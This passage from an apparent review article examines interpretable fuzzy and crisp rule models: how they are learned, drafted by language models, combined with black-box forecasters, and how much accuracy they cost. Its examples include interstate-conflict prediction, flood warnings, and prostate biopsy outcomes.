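The same records can produce different rules if they arrive in a different order. Suppose θ is 0.3 and a "flood" box runs from 0.5 to 0.7 on one input. If a flood case arrives at 0.8, the box expands to include it and is then exactly 0.3 wide. A later flood case at 0.45 would make the box 0.35 wide, so that case starts a new box. If the case at 0.45 had arrived first, the box would have expanded to cover 0.45 to 0.7, and the case at 0.8 would have started the new box.

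Boxes of different classes may overlap. Earlier methods trimmed the boxes until they separated, a step called contraction. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that some training cases then no longer belong to any box, which lowers accuracy. Their method leaves the overlap in place and trains a new set of smaller boxes on the cases inside it, repeating the process where those boxes overlap too. They tested it on six standard datasets, using three values of θ and half the cases for training. Accuracy ranged from 88% to 99%, and storing the average position of the cases in each box raised it in all 18 tests, by 0.6 to 5.6 percentage points. They do not report how many boxes the method created, so we cannot tell how much a person would have to read.

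### Experts choose the words and data fit the numbers

Khaled and colleagues divided the work of building their main model between an expert and a program. The expert first had to keep the number of inputs small, because with three labels for each input, three inputs allow 27 rules but seven allow 2,187. The team used standard membrane physics to combine several measurements, such as temperature and salt concentration, into a single pressure difference, and built a separate model for each type and orientation of membrane. This left three inputs, and they fixed evenly spaced curves for "low", "medium" and "high" on each.

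The program then deleted the rules that hardly ever fired, leaving 15 of the 27, and fitted a formula to each. The average error was 7.0%, compared with 8.2% for clustering. Khaled and colleagues appear to have tuned the formulas by choosing the setting with the lowest error on the test data, so the 7.0% is probably too low. They also picked the best of many clustering runs, so the comparison does not establish which method is more accurate. The mixed model is clearly easier to read, though, because "high" pressure means the same thing in all 15 rules.

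Fixing part of the model in advance limits what the program can learn. Hüllermeier explains that this can speed up learning and reduce overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data. Expert knowledge therefore matters most when data are scarce, as they are for wars between states. If a flood agency had records of only six floods, a program free to move the "heavy rain" curve might place it just below the smallest of the six storms, a mistake that an expert who knew the catchment could prevent.

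The expert may also be wrong. Suppose the "heavy rain" curve starts at 40 mm but the river begins to flood at 30 mm. The program can adjust the rules' conclusions but not the curve. If each rule concludes with a fixed number, as in the original flood system, the rules will therefore treat 35 mm of rain exactly like 5 mm, however many floods the agency records at 35 mm. Hüllermeier notes that purely data-driven models are often more accurate when data is plentiful.

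The fuzzy-tree experiment gives some idea of the size of these effects, although its default curves came from a formula, not an expert. When Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues let the program adjust the curves, average accuracy rose from 76.9% to 79.7%. Nearly all the gain came from one artificial dataset, where accuracy rose from 59.9% to 83.7%. On the other nine, it never rose by more than 2.2 points, and on two it fell slightly, which they attribute to overfitting. Keeping the curves that define the words fixed may therefore reduce accuracy very little on most problems and a great deal on a few.

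### Rules drafted by language models

Large language models can write if-then rules in seconds. In 2025, two related studies tested such rules on a venture capital problem, predicting which company founders will succeed.

In *Reasoning-Based AI for Startup Evaluation (R.A.I.S.E.)*, Preuveneers, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini to explain the success or failure of 200 founders, turn each explanation into a rule, and condense the rules into a short policy. The model then used the policy to judge 60 new founders, ten of whom had succeeded. The basic version predicted success for 40 founders and was right about nine, a precision of 22.5%. Refinements raised the precision to 34.6%, which would be consistent with nine correct picks out of 26. The language model still made the forecasts, so the written policy did not fully determine them.

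*LLM-AR* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) ran the rules directly in a reasoning program called ProbLog. The language model DeepSeek-V3 drafted the rules and gave each one a probability. The system compared these probabilities with the records of past founders, searched for combinations of traits associated with success or failure, and returned the results to the model for revision.

The dataset covered 6,000 founders, 10% of them successful. On founders it had not seen, the system had an average precision of 59.5% and a recall of 8.7%. Among 1,000 such founders, 100 of them successful, it would pick out about 15, including nine of the successful ones, and miss the other 91. Revision had raised precision from 36.1% in the first drafts but lowered recall from 14.2%. Only about 1.9% of startups succeed on this scale, so precision would probably be lower in practice.

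Preuveneers and colleagues used crisp rules, in which each condition either holds or does not, and Chen and colleagues used probabilistic rules, so neither study's rules were fuzzy. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a founder's education has a value of 0.7, work experience has a value of 0.2, and a rule that needs both has a value of 0.6. ProbLog treats all three values as probabilities and multiplies them to get a 0.084 probability of success, so the 0.7 is not a degree of membership in "well educated".

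In *Knowledge Engineering With Large Language Models*, Ioshchikhes, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) built a Mamdani fuzzy system to find wasted energy on a production line for foam panels. People chose two measures of waste and stated nine rules in words. A small language model running on the company's own computers turned the rules into code and proposed the membership functions, for an engineer to review. The system gave the highest priority, 0.9, to a fan in the foaming cabinet, but Ioshchikhes and colleagues did not test whether the priorities were correct. Their automatic check catches code that will not run but not badly placed membership functions, so the engineer's review is the main protection against those.

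*Multi-Modal Generative Fuzzy System* (2026) gives the language model a larger role by having it assess how far each question belongs to each rule's subject area. This removes the need to draw curves, but it also leaves the expert with none to inspect. Such designs are part of a fast-growing field. Dowlatshahi and Beiranvand (2026), in *Fuzzy logic in large language models*, reviewed 70 studies and found that 40 used fuzzy rules alongside a language model, most often to guide its reasoning.

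Language models are now also an alternative to conventional methods for learning crisp rules. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) presents CLIPPER, which scores every rule a language model proposes. Given the same data and constraints, CLIPPER produced better rules than a conventional search.

### From author to reader

Hüllermeier describes the move from hand-written to learned rules as changing the expert's role from "producer" to "consumer" of the model. Experts who write their own rules know what they meant by "high" and why they included each condition, but experts who receive finished rules must work this out. This is one reason Hüllermeier doubts that learned fuzzy rules are as interpretable as hand-written ones. Experts must do the same work when the rules come from a language model.

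In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Rules for Heart Disease Prediction*, Alaswad, Aljaddouh and colleagues (2026) used a dataset of 303 patients and asked two language models for crisp rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rules were 80.3% accurate and GPT-4o's were 70.5% accurate, while a random forest, a large ensemble of decision trees, reached 90.2%. The detailed scores imply 33 positive cases in the test of the rules but 29 in the test of the forest, so the two may not have been tested on the same patients.

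Alaswad and colleagues say that the rules align with medical intuition, although they did not formally evaluate the rules' clinical validity. But GPT-4o's printed rules classify some patients as having no heart disease because they have chest pain during exercise, or because exercise causes a large change in their heart trace. Doctors normally treat both as signs of heart disease. The most likely explanation is that the dataset's outcome labels were reversed. A cardiologist could spot this by reading the rules, but accuracy scores could not reveal it because the same reversal would affect the training and test data.

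Expert review can also improve performance. *What Should an LLM Know?* (2026) tested this in software optimisation by having experts check rules proposed by a language model. The reviewed rules ranked among the best methods on seven of eight tasks. On one task, two experts independently reviewed the same eight claims, and each accepted six. The first expert rewrote the remaining two and kept them, while the second marked two as uncertain and left them out. The overall ranking was the same with either expert's rules, so the test could not show whose judgment was better.

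## How can rules be joined to a black-box forecaster?

A rule shown beside a flood warning may have produced the warning, may belong to a separate model that happens to agree with it, or may come from a model that imitates the neural network that produced it.

Developers have joined rules to forecasters in at least five ways. An expert needs to know, for each way, whether the rule is the real reason for the forecast and what happens when the rule and the forecaster disagree. Several of the best-documented systems use crisp rules, but developers can join fuzzy rules to forecasters in the same ways.

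### A separate model trained on the same outcomes

The simplest approach is to train the rules and the black box separately on the same past records. For each new case, the expert sees a forecast from each model, but only one comes with readable rules. Researchers have used this approach for disputes between states. *Evaluating the interpretability of a hierarchical fuzzy rule-based model for shipbreaking* (2025) gives an industrial example, with a fuzzy rule model and a random forest performing the same task.

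In *Hybrid Predictive Model*, Wang and Lin (2019) trained several crisp rule models and several black boxes on each of four datasets. One dataset records whether customers accepted a coupon recommended by software in their car. The best rule model predicted this correctly for 67.8% of the test cases, and the best black box for 77.4%. Another dataset, from a survey of children's exposure to violence, is used to predict which children will commit delinquent acts. The gap there was smaller, with 88.6% for the best rule model and 90.4% for the best black box.

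These figures limit how often the two models can disagree. With only two possible answers, the models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. On the coupon data, they must therefore disagree in at least 9.6% of cases, the difference between their accuracies, and could disagree in as many as 54.8% if they never made the same mistake. For the survey, the range is 1.8% to 21%, so models with similar accuracy can still disagree quite often.

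The black box does not use these rules to make its forecasts. An expert can use them as a second opinion, but agreement between the rules and the black box is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent specialists, because both models learned from the same records and may have picked up the same errors. When the models disagree, the expert has to choose between them and may not choose well. Developers could help by collecting past cases in which the models disagreed and reporting how often each was right.

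### A surrogate that imitates the forecaster

To build a surrogate, a developer runs many cases through the trained black box and fits the rules to its outputs rather than to the actual outcomes. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of cases in which the surrogate's output matches the black box's.

At 90% fidelity, a surrogate's rules give a different answer from the network in 100 of every 1,000 forecasts. In those cases, the officer might see a flood warning beside a rule that supports no warning. Even when the answers match, the reasons may differ. The network may respond mainly to the river's level upstream, while the surrogate can get the same answers from rainfall because the two usually rise together.

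Average fidelity can also hide failures in the cases that matter most. Suppose the network warns of a flood on 50 days out of 1,000. A surrogate that never predicts a flood would match the network on the other 950 days, for a fidelity of 95%, but would explain none of the warnings. Developers should therefore report fidelity separately for warnings, especially for outcomes as rare as war.

A surrogate can imitate the forecaster across all cases or only near one case. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) introduced LORE, an early local method that uses crisp rules, in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*. They reasoned that a black box may be very complicated overall but fairly simple near a single case.

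LORE copies the case and alters the copies by evolutionary search, keeping those that stay close to the original. It aims for about 1,000 artificial cases, half of which get the same decision from the black box as the original and half the opposite decision. It then trains a small decision tree on these cases. The path the original case follows through the tree becomes the rule.

In one of Guidotti and colleagues' examples, a bank refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. LORE explains the decision with a rule that the system refuses clerks aged 25 or under with incomes of 900 or less. It also looks for counterfactual rules, which are the paths to the opposite decision that require the fewest changes. Here it finds two: an income above 900, or a different job.

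Tests of LORE used data about income, credit and the risk of reoffending, with three types of black box. LORE's tree gave the same answer as the black box for the case being explained 96.2% of the time, so about one explanation in 26 supported a decision that the black box had not made. The reported "fidelity" of 0.993 is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, calculated on the same artificial cases that had trained the tree.

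The counterfactual rules were much less reliable. When Guidotti and colleagues changed a case as the rules suggested, the black box reversed its decision only 58.8% of the time on average. This was better than with the other methods they tried for generating nearby cases, but an applicant who changed jobs on this advice could easily be refused again.

The explanations also varied between runs because the search is partly random, so an applicant who asked twice could get different reasons for the same refusal. Guidotti and colleagues explained each case ten times and compared the inputs that the rules used. For a neural network trained on the credit data, the average overlap was 0.69, where 1 would mean identical sets of inputs.

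### Fuzzy surrogates for a ship's engine

*Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Prediction for Trustworthy Decision-Making in Maritime* (Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and Iakovidis, 2026) applies a fuzzy version of this idea to simulated data from a naval frigate's propulsion system. A neural network predicts whether the gas turbine or its compressor has degraded. To explain a prediction, the program finds similar cases in the data, collects the network's predictions for them, and trains a small fuzzy decision tree on those predictions.

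Two numbers accompany each rule from the tree. If α(x) is the rule's firing strength for case x, K is the class in its conclusion, and ŷ(x) is the network's prediction, then:

- support = the sum of α(x) over all cases
- confidence = the sum of α(x) over the cases where ŷ(x) = K, divided by the support

For example, one rule is that the compressor has degraded if the exhaust pressure is medium and the compressor outlet temperature is medium or high. The rule has a support of 9.8 and a confidence of 0.85, so its firing strengths add up to about 8.3 for cases the network classifies as degraded and 1.5 for cases it classifies as healthy.

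This confidence measures agreement with the network, so an engineer should not read it as the chance that the compressor has degraded. If the network were wrong about every case in the neighbourhood, a rule with a confidence of 1 would also be wrong every time.

The network had an AUC of 0.99 for both the compressor and the turbine, meaning it would rank a random degraded case above a random healthy one 99% of the time. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, did equally well. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues do not test how well the rules predict degradation, and they give no fidelity score. They report mean confidence between 0.07 and 0.39, but the rules they print have values of 0.85 to 1.

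The engineer also sees a ranking of the inputs that most affected the network's output. For the degraded compressor, the top three were air pressure, exhaust pressure and fuel flow. The rules for the same case use exhaust pressure and outlet temperature, so only exhaust pressure appears in both the ranking's top three and the rules, and the highest-ranked input appears in neither rule. The program sets its labels from the range of values in each neighbourhood, so "low" pressure can refer to different values in different explanations.

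When a surrogate and the forecaster disagree, the forecaster's answer stands. A local method has the advantage that the software can check whether the surrogate matches the forecaster on the case in question. If it does not, the software can show the engineer a notice that no reliable explanation is available, instead of a rule for an answer the forecaster did not give.

### Rules first, black box for the rest

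Rules can also make some of the forecasts themselves. Wang and Lin's Hybrid Rule Set, which uses crisp rules, checks each new case first against a short set of rules for a positive answer and then against a set for a negative one. If no rule applies, the black box makes the forecast. Coverage, which Wang and Lin call "transparency", is the share of cases to which at least one rule applies.

The training program looks for the rules that give the lowest value of:

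error rate + α₁ × number of conditions − α₂ × coverage

The developer sets the penalty for complexity with α₁ and the reward for coverage with α₂. If α₂ is 0.05, for instance, the program allows up to half a percentage point more errors to cover another 10% of cases with rules of the same length.

On census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, two rules covered 71.6% of the test cases. The whole system was 85.0% accurate, compared with 85.6% for the black box alone. On the survey of children, two rules covered 80% of cases, and accuracy was 90.6%, slightly above the black box's 90.4%. But on the coupon data and on records of police stops, accuracy fell steadily as the rules covered more cases.

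When a rule covers a case, it is the actual reason for the forecast. But both census rules predict a low income. One applies to people with limited education and no capital gains or losses, and the other to younger, unmarried people who work short hours and have no capital gains. Every prediction of a high income therefore came from the black box, without a reason. A conflict forecaster could have the same problem. Most pairs of states are at peace, so a few rules about distant countries might cover 90% of pairs and leave every warning to the neural network. Developers should report both coverage and fidelity separately for each outcome.

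In this system, the black box processes only the cases that no rule covers, so the user never sees it disagree with the rules. If a case fits both a positive and a negative rule, the positive rule takes priority.

Coverage is also hard to control. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) reports that training Hybrid Rule Set repeatedly with identical settings can produce very different rules and coverage, because the search is random. An agency that promised reasons for 80% of its forecasts would have to check coverage after each retraining.

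Adding rules can also improve a weak black box. In *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (2025), crisp logic rules raised a support vector machine's accuracy on autism screening from 72.6% to 94.0%. Random forests gained very little on some datasets, so much of the improvement probably reflects how poorly the support vector machine did on its own.

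### Letting the user choose

Pan, Wang and Hara (2020), in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, let the user decide, case by case, whether to accept a rule's prediction or use the black box's instead. Their companion rule list orders crisp rules, usually with the most accurate first, and assigns each case to the first rule it fits. The table shows their example for the survey of children.

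| Position in the list | Share of cases | Accuracy of the rule | Accuracy of the black box on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 66.0% | 69.7% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 61.8% | 67.3% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 52.4% | 71.4% |

A user who accepted only the top rule would have a readable reason for 83.7% of cases without losing accuracy. Accepting all four rules would lower overall accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and nearly half of that loss would come from the last rule, which covers very few children.

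The top rule also shows why someone should read the rules. As printed, it predicts no delinquency for children whose friends have never broken into a place to steal and who have themselves been attacked with a weapon. If it covered 83.7% of cases, more than four in five of the children would have been attacked, so the "Yes" in the attack condition is probably a misprint for "No".

The accuracy figures are less helpful when the rule and the black box disagree, because users then need to know how often each is right in those cases, and the list does not include this. If both are 93.3% accurate, each must be right in exactly half of their disagreements. For the rule in position 2, the rule is 66.0% accurate and the black box 69.7%. If the two disagreed in 10% of those cases, the black box would be right in about 69% of the disagreements, so the choice would matter more than a user might infer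 from the small gap in accuracy.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether it helps to take the black box into account when training the rules. They compared their method with two others that trained rule lists independently and added the black box afterwards. With a random forest as the black box, their method had the highest average accuracy across all levels of coverage on seven of eight datasets, though by only 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points.

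They then asked 154 people, mostly students, to choose between rules and a black box after seeing the estimated accuracy of each. About 80% accepted a rule if it was no more than 4% less accurate than the black box, and at least 30% preferred a rule even when it was 25% less accurate. The survey measured preferences, so it does not show whether people would choose the right prediction when a rule and a black box actually disagree.

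### Handing over from fuzzy rules

In *Application of Fuzzy Classifiers to Hybrid Interpretable Models*, Tomofuji, Vernon and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a fuzzy rule-based classifier handles as many cases as possible and passes the difficult ones to a random forest. They describe the results on real-world datasets as promising for accuracy and interpretability.

Coverage is harder to define for fuzzy rules because a rule can apply to a very small degree. A developer has to set a minimum firing strength below which the case goes to the black box. Suppose the flood agency keeps only its high-risk rule, sets the minimum at 0.5, and the soil is saturated. With 61 mm of rain, the rule fires at 0.525 and determines the forecast. With 59 mm, it fires at 0.475 and the network makes the forecast instead. This minimum reintroduces the kind of sharp cutoff that fuzzy sets remove. If the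 agency reports coverage, it should also report the minimum firing strength, since lowering it would increase coverage without improving any rule.

### A network that corrects the rules

In a handover, each forecast comes from either the rules or the black box. RUNES, the system in *What Comes Next and Why* (Bauerschmidt, Valera and Vreeken, 2026), instead adds the two together to predict the next event in a sequence, such as a customer's next purchase. Its rules are crisp and have time limits. In one example, a customer who bought a computer case 1 to 43 days ago and a processor 2 to 21 days ago is likely to buy a motherboard or a power supply next.

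The program learns the rules and freezes them. It then trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to correct the rules' errors. Each rule that applies adds a score to every possible next event, and the network adds its own scores. The event with the highest total becomes the forecast.

Suppose the rules give the motherboard a score of 2 and the power supply a score of 1. If the network adds 0.2 to the motherboard and 1.5 to the power supply, the totals are 2.2 and 2.5, and the forecast changes from the motherboard to the power supply. The user can see exactly how much each rule and the network contributed, but not why the network added more to the power supply. The rules help determine the forecast, but their share varies from case to case.

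Bauerschmidt and colleagues report that the network rarely overturned correct rule predictions (3%) but corrected many errors (17%). Both figures are shares of all the cases in which at least one rule applied. The rules were right in 43% of these cases and wrong in 57%, so the network overturned about 7% of the correct predictions (3/43) and corrected about 30% of the wrong ones (17/57).

These are averages over four very different datasets. The percentages in the last two columns below are approximate because they come from rounded figures.

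| Dataset | Cases where a rule applied | Correct rule predictions overturned | Wrong rule predictions corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holidays | 97% | almost none | almost all |
| Chorales | 55% | 30% | 19% |
| Rolling Mill | 88% | 8% | 59% |
| Amazon | 17% | 9% | 18% |

On the musical data in Chorales, the network replaced nearly a third of the rules' correct predictions with wrong ones. On the Amazon purchases, no rule applied in 83% of cases, so the user would usually have no rule to read. The averages also leave out a fifth dataset, Commits, on which the rules alone were 19.6% accurate and the combined system 18.3%.

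The forecast often depends heavily on the network even when rules apply. On Rolling Mill, the rules alone were 34.1% accurate and the combined system 70.4%, close to the 71.2% of a transformer with no rules. A user who saw only the rules for each forecast would be misled about how the system reached it.

Bauerschmidt and colleagues suggest trusting the rules when the network's prediction matches theirs and including the network's correction otherwise. A user would therefore always use the combined forecast, and treat the rules as its explanation only when the two predict the same event. The researchers also found that, on Rolling Mill, large changes to the forecast probabilities were rarely mistaken, while small changes that altered the prediction often were. On Chorales, the network never improved a prediction that the rules made with fairly high confidence. Thresholds like these could help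 a user decide when to overrule the network, but they came from the test data, so developers would need to confirm them on new cases.

### Rules that choose or weight several forecasters

Rules can also set the weight of each forecaster in a combined forecast. Collopy and Armstrong's rule-based forecasting, an early system of this kind, used experts' knowledge to combine standard statistical methods. *Fuzzy rule-based ensemble with use of linguistic associations mining* (Štěpničková, Štěpnička and Sikora, 2013) points out that its rules were crisp although many of their conditions were vague. For example, a rule might add exactly 10% to a method's weight if the recent trend was unstable.

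They replaced these with fuzzy rules. For example, if the data have medium skewness and vary extremely little, one rule gives a fairly big weight to the decomposition method, which splits a series into parts such as trend and season. They found no reliable expert knowledge about when each method works, so they searched for rules in 99 past series. A rule needed a confidence above 0.7 and a support above 0.04, or about four of the 99 series, so some rules may rest on very little evidence.

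A system that uses fuzzy rules to combine forecasters has to beat a simple average of their forecasts, which Štěpničková and colleagues describe as a hard benchmark. *Towards Responsible Time Series Forecasting* (Kälin and Portmann, 2026) compares such a system with the simple average for Swiss electricity demand. The system combines nine models that forecast demand 24 hours ahead. Its fuzzy rules describe current conditions, such as uncertain weather or volatile demand, and give more weight to the models that had smaller errors under similar conditions in the past.

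The rules use interval type-2 fuzzy sets. The range of degrees, which reflected two hydrologists' disagreement in the flood example, depends here on how unusual the conditions are:

lower degree = upper degree × exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here x is the current value, μ is its past average and σ is its standard deviation. The lower and upper degrees are equal when x equals μ. When x is two standard deviations from μ, the lower degree is about 14% of the upper one.

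Between July and September 2025, the average error was 7.52% with the fuzzy weights, 7.60% with equal weights and 7.81% for the best single model. About a quarter of the improvement over the best single model came from the rules, and the rest came from averaging. The test covered less than one summer, so it did not measure how the weights would perform during a cold winter.

*Fuzzy-MoE* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies fuzzy weighting inside a single neural system. The system contains several small networks, called experts, each with its own fuzzy rule. It reduces recent data to a few numbers, measures the degree to which each number fits each rule, and multiplies a rule's degrees to get its firing strength r. Each expert's weight is proportional to exp(r/τ), where τ is a setting called the temperature.

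Guo and colleagues compared these fuzzy rules with an ordinary neural network that assigns the weights. The fuzzy version's squared error was lower in all 12 comparisons, by about 1% to 11%. They also deleted rules to test whether the system used them. On weather data, removing the rule that fired most strongly increased the average error by 0.044, while removing the weakest increased it by 0.002.

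The rules therefore affect the forecast, but a person could learn little from reading them, because their conditions refer to numbers that the system generates internally, not to named quantities such as "rain" or "temperature". The rules may also have less control over the weights than their if-then form suggests. On one dataset, errors were lowest when τ was 5, though they varied very little across the settings tried. At that setting, a network whose rule fires completely gets only exp(1/5), or 1.22, times the weight of a network whose rule does not fire at all. If one of four networks had a rule that fired completely and the other three rules did not fire, it would get 29% of the weight and the others 24% each, so all four would contribute almost equally to every forecast.

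Even a readable weighting rule explains only why the system relied on a particular forecaster. A Swiss grid operator might learn that one model got more weight because demand was volatile. If that model is a large ensemble of trees, the operator still does not know why it predicts high demand tomorrow. The explanation is more complete when the forecaster is simple, such as one that repeats demand from an earlier period.

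Weighting rules make no forecast of their own that could conflict with the forecasters' predictions. However, averaging those predictions hides the differences between them. If one model predicts 6,000 megawatts and another predicts 8,000, equal weights give 7,000, which neither model predicted. An operator would need to see the separate forecasts as well as the weights.

### The five arrangements compared

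| Arrangement | Systems | Is the rule the real reason for the forecast? | What happens in a disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model | Rule models for coupons and delinquency (crisp); shipbreaking model (fuzzy) | No | The expert sees both forecasts and has to choose |
| Surrogate | LORE (crisp); maritime system (fuzzy) | No, the rule imitates the forecaster | The forecaster's answer stands, and the rule supports a different one |
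| Handover | Hybrid Rule Set and companion rule lists (crisp); fuzzy classifier with a random forest (fuzzy) | Yes, when the forecast comes from a rule | The rule takes priority, except in companion lists, where the user chooses |
| Correcting network | RUNES (crisp) | Partly | The network can overturn the rules |
| Weighting several forecasters | Rule-based forecasting (crisp); statistical ensemble, Swiss electricity system and Fuzzy-MoE (fuzzy) | Only for the choice of forecaster | The rules make no forecast, and the weights settle disagreements between forecasters |

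## How much accuracy do readable rules cost?

Nearly twenty years before the 2026 articles, Marwala supervised a study that compared fuzzy rules with a neural network on disputes between states. The two models were almost equally accurate, but the rules were hard to read, and a simplified version was clearly less accurate. In later medical comparisons, readable models lose anywhere from almost no accuracy to a great deal, depending on the data, how short the rules have to be and which black box the researchers compare them with.

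### Two fuzzy rules against a neural network

Tettey (2007), in *A Computational Intelligence Approach to Modelling Interstate Conflict*, a master's dissertation at the University of the Witwatersrand, used records of militarised interstate disputes, in which states threaten, display or use military force. Seven variables describe each pair of states:

| Variable | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Democracy | The lower of the two states' democracy scores, from −10 to 10 |
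| Dependency | Trade between the two as a share of national income, for the less dependent state |
| Capability | How far the stronger state exceeds the weaker in population, industry and military strength |
| Alliance | Whether they have a defence treaty or neutrality pact |
| Contiguity | Whether they share a border |
| Distance | How far apart their capitals are |
| Major power | Whether either state is a major power |

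*Artificial Intelligence for Conflict Management* (Habtemariam, Marwala and Lagazio, 2007) uses the same dataset and describes it more fully. Each record covers one pair of states in one year between 1946 and 1992. The dataset leaves out pairs of distant, weak states, which rarely fight, and includes only the first year of each dispute, because the aim is to predict how disputes start.

Of the 27,737 records, 892 are disputes. A model trained on all of them could achieve high accuracy by predicting peace every time, so Tettey trained both models on a balanced set of 500 disputes and 500 peaceful cases. That left 26,737 records for testing, including 392 disputes (about 1.5%).

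The neural network was small, with nine units between its inputs and its output. The other model was a Takagi–Sugeno system, whose rules end in formulas. Tettey built versions with one to ten rules and tested each by cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the training data, testing on the remaining tenth, and repeating until every tenth had been used for testing. The version with two rules had the lowest error.

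On the test records, the neural network had an AUC of 0.8141 and the two fuzzy rules had 0.8135, so each model would rank a random dispute above a random peaceful case about 81% of the time. Habtemariam and colleagues give a standard error of about 0.01 for a neural network tested on the same number of cases, so the difference of 0.0006 is well within the sampling error.

Tettey picked the training records at random rather than from earlier years, so a model could be trained on a pair's record from 1985 and then tested on the same pair in 1984. Neither figure therefore shows how well the models would have forecast the future, and both probably overstate the models' accuracy.

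### What an analyst would have seen

An analyst cannot tell from an AUC how many warnings to expect, because that number depends on the threshold above which the model gives a warning. The developer has to choose this threshold. The table shows the results at the thresholds Tettey chose.

| | Neural network | Two fuzzy rules |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes caught | 303 | 314 |
| Disputes missed | 89 | 77 |
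| False alarms | 6,945 | 8,378 |
| Share of warnings that were right | 4.2% | 3.6% |

An analyst using the fuzzy rules would have received 8,692 warnings, with about 27 false alarms for every correct one. A pair with a warning was still about two and a half times as likely to have a dispute as a pair picked at random. But nobody could investigate all the warnings, and an analyst who looked into a few dozen might find only one or two real disputes.

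The 11 extra disputes the fuzzy model caught, which Tettey counts as an advantage, came with 1,433 extra false alarms, or about 130 for each. Since the two models rank cases about equally well, lowering the neural network's threshold would probably have caught more disputes with a similar increase in false alarms.

There are many false alarms partly because Tettey set the thresholds by giving equal weight to the percentage of disputes caught and the percentage of peaceful cases correctly identified. One percentage point is about four disputes but 263 peaceful cases, so this method accepts about 67 more false alarms to catch one more dispute. A foreign ministry might accept that trade-off for a war but not for a brief naval stand-off, and the dataset counts both as disputes.

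The published figures contain two small inconsistencies, neither of which affects the overall result. Tettey's text says the fuzzy rules were right about 69.9% of peaceful cases, but the counts give 68.2%. The fuzzy model's dispute counts also add up to 391 instead of 392. *Neuro-fuzzy modeling and fuzzy rule extraction applied to conflict management* (2006), an earlier conference paper on the same work, reports that the model caught 80.36% of disputes. That is 315 out of 392, which may account for the missing case.

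### The price of simplifying the rules

The two rules that matched the neural network each had seven conditions, one for every variable, and ended in a formula with seven coefficients and a constant. Tettey judged them too complex to interpret and began simplifying them.

Tettey removed capability, distance and major power, reasoning that the remaining variables were easier to describe with fuzzy sets. With four inputs left, the AUC fell from 0.8135 to 0.74. Tettey calls this loss "minimal", but the chance of ranking a random peaceful case above a random dispute rose from about 19% to 26%. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, so the simplified rules lost nearly a quarter of the original model's advantage over guessing.

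Tettey then dropped dependency from the four-input version because its two fuzzy sets overlapped so much. The rules printed in plain words therefore use only democracy, alliance and contiguity, and Tettey gives no AUC for them. Leaving out dependency and capability may have reduced accuracy, because a separate analysis of the neural network ranked them as its two most influential inputs.

Some of the loss in accuracy may have been avoidable. Tettey kept alliance and contiguity, which are yes-or-no facts that gain nothing from fuzzy sets, but removed distance and capability, which vary continuously. "The capitals are close together", for example, is a natural fuzzy condition. A different choice of four inputs might have produced rules that were just as short and more accurate. The study therefore shows how much accuracy was lost in one attempt at simplification, which may be more than simplification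 requires.

### A stronger rival on the same disputes

A better black box than the neural network was available for these data. Habtemariam and colleagues trained a support vector machine, the older type of classifier also used in the maritime study, on 500 disputes and 500 peaceful cases from the same dataset. It reached an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.81 for their own neural network, a statistically significant difference. It caught slightly fewer disputes than the network (295 compared with 297) but raised far fewer false alarms (5,431 compared with 6,881).

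Tettey's full fuzzy model was about 0.03 behind this rival, and the four-input version was 0.10 behind. The comparison is approximate because the two studies may have used different random samples. *Fuzzy sets for modeling interstate conflict* (2011), a later book chapter, compares the two kinds of model directly and also finds a marginal advantage for the support vector machine, but notes that the fuzzy model can be interpreted in words.

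A companion chapter, *Rough sets for modeling interstate conflict* (2011), tests the other kind of readable model that Marwala favours. The rough-set rules were easier to read than the fuzzy ones but less accurate. On this dataset, accuracy fell with each gain in readability, first from the support vector machine to the full fuzzy rules, and then from those to either the simplified fuzzy rules or the rough sets.

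Conflict forecasters now attempt a harder task than predicting whether a dispute will start. The VIEWS project, run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, forecasts how many people armed conflict will kill in each country each month, up to three years ahead. Its 2023/24 competition asked entrants for a probability distribution over possible death tolls in future months, and its scoring penalized false confidence as well as wrong totals. The 2007 results therefore provide little evidence of how well fuzzy rules would forecast death tolls.

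### Fuzzy rules in medicine

Medical researchers have tested fuzzy and other readable rules on many more cases, but they often compare them with simple formulas instead of strong black boxes.

*Machine-Learning-Based Tool to Predict Target Prostate Biopsy Outcomes* (Checcucci, Rosati and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses six inputs, including the result of a physical examination and a radiologist's rating of a scan, to predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. A set of 29 fuzzy rules classifies as many patients as it can, and a support vector machine classifies the rest.

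The rules covered 64.1% of the 1,448 patients whose records were used to build the system. The published accuracy figures imply that the rules were right for about 75% of the patients they covered, while the support vector machine was right for about 58% of the rest. The support vector machine received only the patients who fitted no rule, so this difference does not mean that the rules were the better model.

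The combined system was compared with logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.78, against 0.75 for the combined system on the same patients. On 181 later patients, the combined system was more accurate, at 69.1% against 66.9%, a difference of only four patients. Predicting cancer for every man would have been right 65.7% of the time.

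The two models also made different kinds of error on the later patients. The combined system would have spared 28 men a biopsy, 11 of whom had cancer. Logistic regression would have spared 54, of whom 26 had cancer. The detailed results show that the system identified 92.1% of the men with cancer (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 38.2% of the men without cancer (its specificity). Logistic regression had a specificity of 57.8%. The abstract mistakenly reports the system's 92.1% sensitivity as its specificity.

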